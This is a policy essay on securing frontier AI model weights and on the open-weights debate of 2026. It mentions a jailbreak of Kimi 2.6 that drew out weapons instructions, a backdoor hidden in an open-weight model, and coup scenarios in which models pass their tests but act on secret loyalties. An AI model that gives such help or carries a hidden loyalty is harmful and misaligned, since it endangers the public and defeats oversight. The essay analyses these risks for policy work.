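Each developer that stays out matters because a thief needs only one model. Suppose five developers have similar models, each with a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a year. The chance of at least one theft is 41 percent. It falls to 17 percent if four of them cut their own risk to 2 percent, and to below 10 percent if the fifth does the same. The last developer's decision makes a large difference to everyone else, which is a good reason for a rule that covers all of them.

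### Objections to a binding standard

Security rules can go out of date faster than officials revise them. Daily Sabah reported that on 2 December the NSA warned that unpublished discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though officials added that the danger was not immediate and widespread. A law that named one encryption method could still require it after it had been broken. Thresholds based on training computation also go out of date, since developers now get more of their gains from later training and from computing used while a model answers. The usual remedy is to write the goal into law and leave the methods to a standard that experts revise. The chemical programme shows that this fails if nobody revises the standard, so the law should also set a date for each review.

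Companies may also learn to pass inspections without becoming secure. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that fixed rules encourage firms to treat compliance as a checklist. In the payment card industry, some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. Tests that imitate a real attack are harder to pass without being secure, because the result depends on whether the attackers reach the weights. But even a good test covers only the routes its attackers try, and a private company's hackers cannot fully imitate a foreign state.

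The cost of security rules is a weaker objection for frontier AI developers than for companies in some other industries. Small defence contractors, especially those with fewer than 50 employees, report that security rules keep them out of government work. Companies that can afford to train a frontier model are rarely small, and a revenue threshold like California's $500 million exempts most of those that are. It is harder to decide which rules should apply to a new developer with rich investors and almost no revenue. Exempting it would leave valuable model weights poorly guarded, but applying every rule might help its larger rivals. The government could offer it free testing and advice, as it already does for some defence contractors.

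Strict rules could also slow American developers but not their Chinese competitors. A common standard would slow American developers equally, so none would fall behind another by complying. They could still fall behind Chinese competitors, unless stronger security also stopped those competitors from stealing their work.

#### Government help and government access

Some protection depends on help that only a state can provide. Brianna Rosen wants developers to receive classified threat assessments, and Mitch and colleagues add government penetration testing and access to official programmes for vetting staff. Governments could provide this help without a new law. Access to the vetting programmes would also fill a gap in the draft SL5 standard, which expresses uncertainty about whether a private company can adequately vet its most trusted employees by itself.

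An agency that helps to guard the weights may learn how to gain access to them. The NSA, one of the agencies that could test developers' defences, also spies on foreign governments and designed the Clipper chip. In June 2026 the US government went beyond advice and decided which organisations could use Mythos 5. OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that while he supported extensive safety testing, he did not like "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times.

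Congress could reduce this risk by separating the two roles. A civilian agency without an intelligence mission could test the defences, and the law could forbid it from keeping a copy of the weights or sharing what it learned for other purposes. The government can warn a company about a hacking group without access to the model. Vetting is harder to separate, because a government that decides who may work near the weights gains some power over the company. These limits also would not stop a government from using other laws against a developer, as happened when Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon led to the company being designated a supply chain risk.

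## Whether the weights of powerful models should be kept closed

Rules on weight security apply only while developers keep their weights closed. Under the European code of practice, for example, the security duties end once a developer publishes the weights. Lawmakers who want to keep a dangerous model from people who would misuse it must therefore also decide whether developers may publish its weights.

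Whether to keep the weights of powerful models closed became a public dispute in July 2026. Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models, and some US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the leading developers of closed models of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

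### The argument for closure

The argument depends on four claims:

- Some abilities of powerful models are dangerous in the wrong hands.
- Safeguards fail once other people hold the weights.
- Nobody can undo a release.
- Keeping the weights closed prevents more harm than it causes.

Both sides largely accept that safeguards fail and that a release is permanent. Microsoft and NVIDIA publicly defend open weights, but they warn in a joint paper on managing the risks that a provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The US government's testing centre, CAISI, notes that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist hostile prompts well.

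Closed models' safeguards fail too, but their developers can notice the misuse and respond, which is the main advantage of keeping a model closed. CBS News reports that people used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic noticed, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. The security company Mindgard spent a week getting Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi 2.6 to describe how to make bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard did this through the model's instructions, without altering its weights, and got no reply when it warned Moonshot. If someone did the same on their own machines, Moonshot might never find out.

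### How dangerous published models are

SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The tasks involved offensive hacking and biology that could be used for either medicine or weapons. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability, and it refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

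Someone who wants help with such tasks therefore doesn't even need to remove GLM-5.2's safeguards. But a refusal rate shows only whether a model will try to help, and the danger depends on whether that help lets someone do harm they couldn't have done otherwise.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. The two were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI similarly rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

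A model can be close to the frontier and still fail to complete an attack. For *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and set it a series of multi-stage attack scenarios. The model often completed the early stages but didn't finish any scenario. A skilled attacker could still have used it for the stages it completed. Two months later, Z.ai considered its next model, GLM-5.3, good enough at hacking that it delayed publishing the weights.

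For biology, developers have acted on weaker evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A developer that published the weights of such a model would give up those safeguards.

#### Risk beyond what other tools already allow

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with other tools. Suppose a hundred groups attempt a certain kind of attack each year, and two succeed using textbooks, search engines and existing models. If three would succeed with a newly published model, its marginal risk is one extra successful attack a year.

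In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to estimate the marginal risk of open models. They say researchers should identify a specific threat, establish how large the risk is and how good the defences are without open models, look for evidence of added harm, and ask how easily defenders could adapt. They found that existing research was too limited to establish the marginal risk for many kinds of misuse. Models have improved greatly since then, so neither low nor high estimates from 2024 are a safe guide to Kimi K3.

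Marginal risk is a fair measure for a single release, but it can mislead when people apply it to a series of releases. If there were two successful attacks a year and five releases in a row each raised that number by 20 percent, the total would grow to about five a year, though each release would have added less than one. A government that used this measure would therefore also need to compare risk against a fixed starting point, such as the risk in a particular year.

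The comparison should also include the misuse of closed models. If attackers can already trick a closed model into helping them, an open model with the same abilities adds less, though by using it they avoid the risk that a developer will notice and close their account.

### The letter of July 2026

On 24 July NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed an open letter defending open weights. PPC Land puts the number of organisations that signed that day at 77. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, and Anthropic was not among them.

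Many signatories would profit from open weights. The State of AI points out that NVIDIA would sell more chips if thousands of companies ran their own models than if five providers served everyone. Developers of closed models would also profit from restrictions on their open-weight competitors. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't settle whether the claims are true.

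The letter in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its signatories still think a ban would be the wrong response, for reasons of research, competition, independence and defence.

Supporters of open weights compare them to open-source software, in which many people can find and fix flaws. But engineers can't read and correct weights as they can source code. According to Help Net Security, researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in an open-weight model from Alibaba, and warned that almost nothing companies run today would detect it. Open weights still have an advantage over a closed service because outsiders can look for such faults, though they may not find them.

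The argument about competition is stronger. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can sell access to a published model, so rival hosts push the price towards the cost of computing. Startups and universities can also adapt a good model without paying to train one. If new releases stopped, they would keep the models they already have, but these would gradually fall behind.

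Users of open weights also become less dependent on a supplier. A company can keep confidential data on its own machines, and an order like the one that cut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would not stop its copy from working. But the company takes on work that a supplier would otherwise do. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Cooley, lists securing the machines, monitoring use and filtering inappropriate content, and notes that the company often has no promise from a supplier to cover legal claims. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models also make it harder for a government to interfere with citizens' access to information.

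#### Hugging Face's investigation

The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. Hugging Face had tested this earlier in July. After the break-in, it wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruder had done.

Fortune reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's Opus and Fable models blocked much of this work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that, because the model ran there, no attacker data or credentials left the company's systems. GLM-5.2's readiness to help with hacking, which counted against it in SaferAI's test, was probably an advantage here.

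Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It also writes that the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and a provider could have avoided the problem by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them. But that would not have kept the data in-house, and a company under attack can't wait days for approval.

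Closure did not prevent the attack either, since the agents that carried it out ran on OpenAI's own closed models.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would address neither of the dangers that worry him most. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. Such a government could train its model in secret and give it only to its army and police, so it makes no difference whether other models are open. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have seriously flawed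 goals. He writes that open weights may increase this risk and that testing should show whether they do, but that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks.

Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He rejects their claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he says a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

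The disagreement over defence therefore depends partly on how quickly defenders can respond. If a closed model is five months ahead of open ones at hacking, software companies can use it in those months to find and fix many of the flaws in their products. But five months is little time to prepare for a new virus. To prevent harm from one, developers would have to withhold the dangerous ability until a defence was ready, and this would fail if even one of them published it.

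Instead of a ban, Amodei wants to keep powerful chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Chips are easier to control than published files. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly concludes that export controls can still work after developers lose control of weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

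Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports accusations that Anthropic was protecting its closed-model business. Amodei's rejection of a ban goes against that interest, but his other proposals could still help Anthropic. Reducing distillation would weaken some rivals, and a strict safety test might stop them from publishing their best models. He does not say how dangerous a model would have to be to fail the test.

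### Sole use of a powerful system

Strict custody of the most powerful model's weights creates a danger even if nobody steals them, because a few executives or officials may be the only people who can use the model.

Someone who wants to seize a country has so far needed the help of many other people, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Political or military leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build systems that pass their tests but later act on secret loyalties. A small group could also have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

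No coup of this kind has happened, and the argument assumes AI much more capable than today's. Publishing a model's weights would also address only part of the risk it describes, because doing so would end exclusive access to the model but would not stop a president from replacing soldiers with obedient machines.

Controls on insiders address only part of the argument. Two-person approval and narrow interfaces can stop an employee who acts alone, and they make it harder to plant a secret loyalty in a model unnoticed. They do much less to constrain whoever appoints the approvers. A chief executive who can dismiss a weight custodian or declare an operation authorised doesn't need to steal the weights. Government custody would give the same power to the officials in charge.

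Davidson and colleagues want developers to enforce rules against misuse, check models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several independent groups. They want governments to strengthen oversight and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures depend on people the leaders can't dismiss, such as outside auditors who see the same usage logs as the company. Dividing the decryption key for the weights among independent holders could let them refuse a dangerous use, as long as nobody already had an unencrypted copy.

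#### Leaks and rivals as a check

A leak or a rival's equally good model would also end a group's exclusive access. Journalists, opposition parties or other states could then use similar abilities to discover and resist a plot by that group. On this view, very strong security could make a country less safe by removing the last accidental check on whoever controls the model.

However, a leak would give the same abilities to criminals and terrorists. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights would have little reason to use them to protect another country's constitution.

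Equal access to weights also doesn't mean equal power. At sixteen chips per copy of a model the size of Kimi K3, a government with 100,000 chips could run 6,250 copies, while a newspaper with sixteen chips could run one. The newspaper would be better off than with no model, but it could hardly match the government's agents.

Leaks could also intensify racing, because a developer that expects to lose its lead has less reason to slow down for safety. Under its current policy, for example, Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Giving selected courts, legislators and independent researchers supervised access would provide some of the same check with less danger, though it matters a great deal who selects them.

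### Delay, vetting and thresholds

Developers have begun to try options between publishing weights immediately and keeping them closed permanently. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Selected security partners tested the model during that time, and Z.ai then published the weights.

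A delay helps if defenders use it to fix flaws that the model would reveal. Two weeks is enough for some urgent repairs, but many organisations take longer to install an update. Z.ai also planned to strengthen its safety controls during the delay, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove any controls built into the model. A delay of several months would help more, but would make the model less competitive when it was released.

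OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August about open models with such skills, three weeks after OpenAI joined the letter defending open weights. Vetted access keeps the weights closed and could have let Hugging Face's investigators work without interruption. But the provider, or a government that pressures it, decides who qualifies, and a small company may not.

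DeepSeek chose a threshold. Under a policy from December 2026, it assesses each new model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. Inc. Russia describes three levels:

| Level | Ability in the dangerous area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open models | The standard checks |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open models, but below the leading closed ones | A further risk assessment, approval by an internal ethics committee and possibly a staged release |
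| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models in at least one area | Confirmation of a sufficient safety margin |

If an L3 model lacks that margin, DeepSeek can delay it, replace it with another version or limit some of the model's abilities. It can also keep the weights closed while selling access to the model. The company says it does not intend to abandon open weights, and it has not yet announced that it will keep any particular model closed.

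The policy applies the idea of marginal risk, that a model weaker than those already available adds little risk. It has the same weakness over a series of releases, because a model that is L3 today may become L2 once closed models improve, without becoming any safer. An absolute threshold, such as the ability to guide a novice through every stage of making a biological weapon, would not shift as other models improved, but it is much harder to test. Testers would also have to test a version of the model with its refusals removed, because somebody is likely to remove them after release.

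The Manhattan Institute wants thresholds to lead to more releases. American developers have asked Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The institute proposes that in return they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. It admits that only a narrow range of models is both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

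American policy does not yet apply the same test to open-weight and closed models. Cooley cites reports that the White House's voluntary guidelines for reviewing frontier models leave out open-weight models. If so, officials would review only the models that developers can still withdraw after release.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would be in danger too. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness as well as security and controllability. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance the two. If Chinese developers kept publishing models as good as those their American rivals withheld, keeping American weights closed would delay public access to a new hacking ability by roughly the four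 to seven months that AISI measured.
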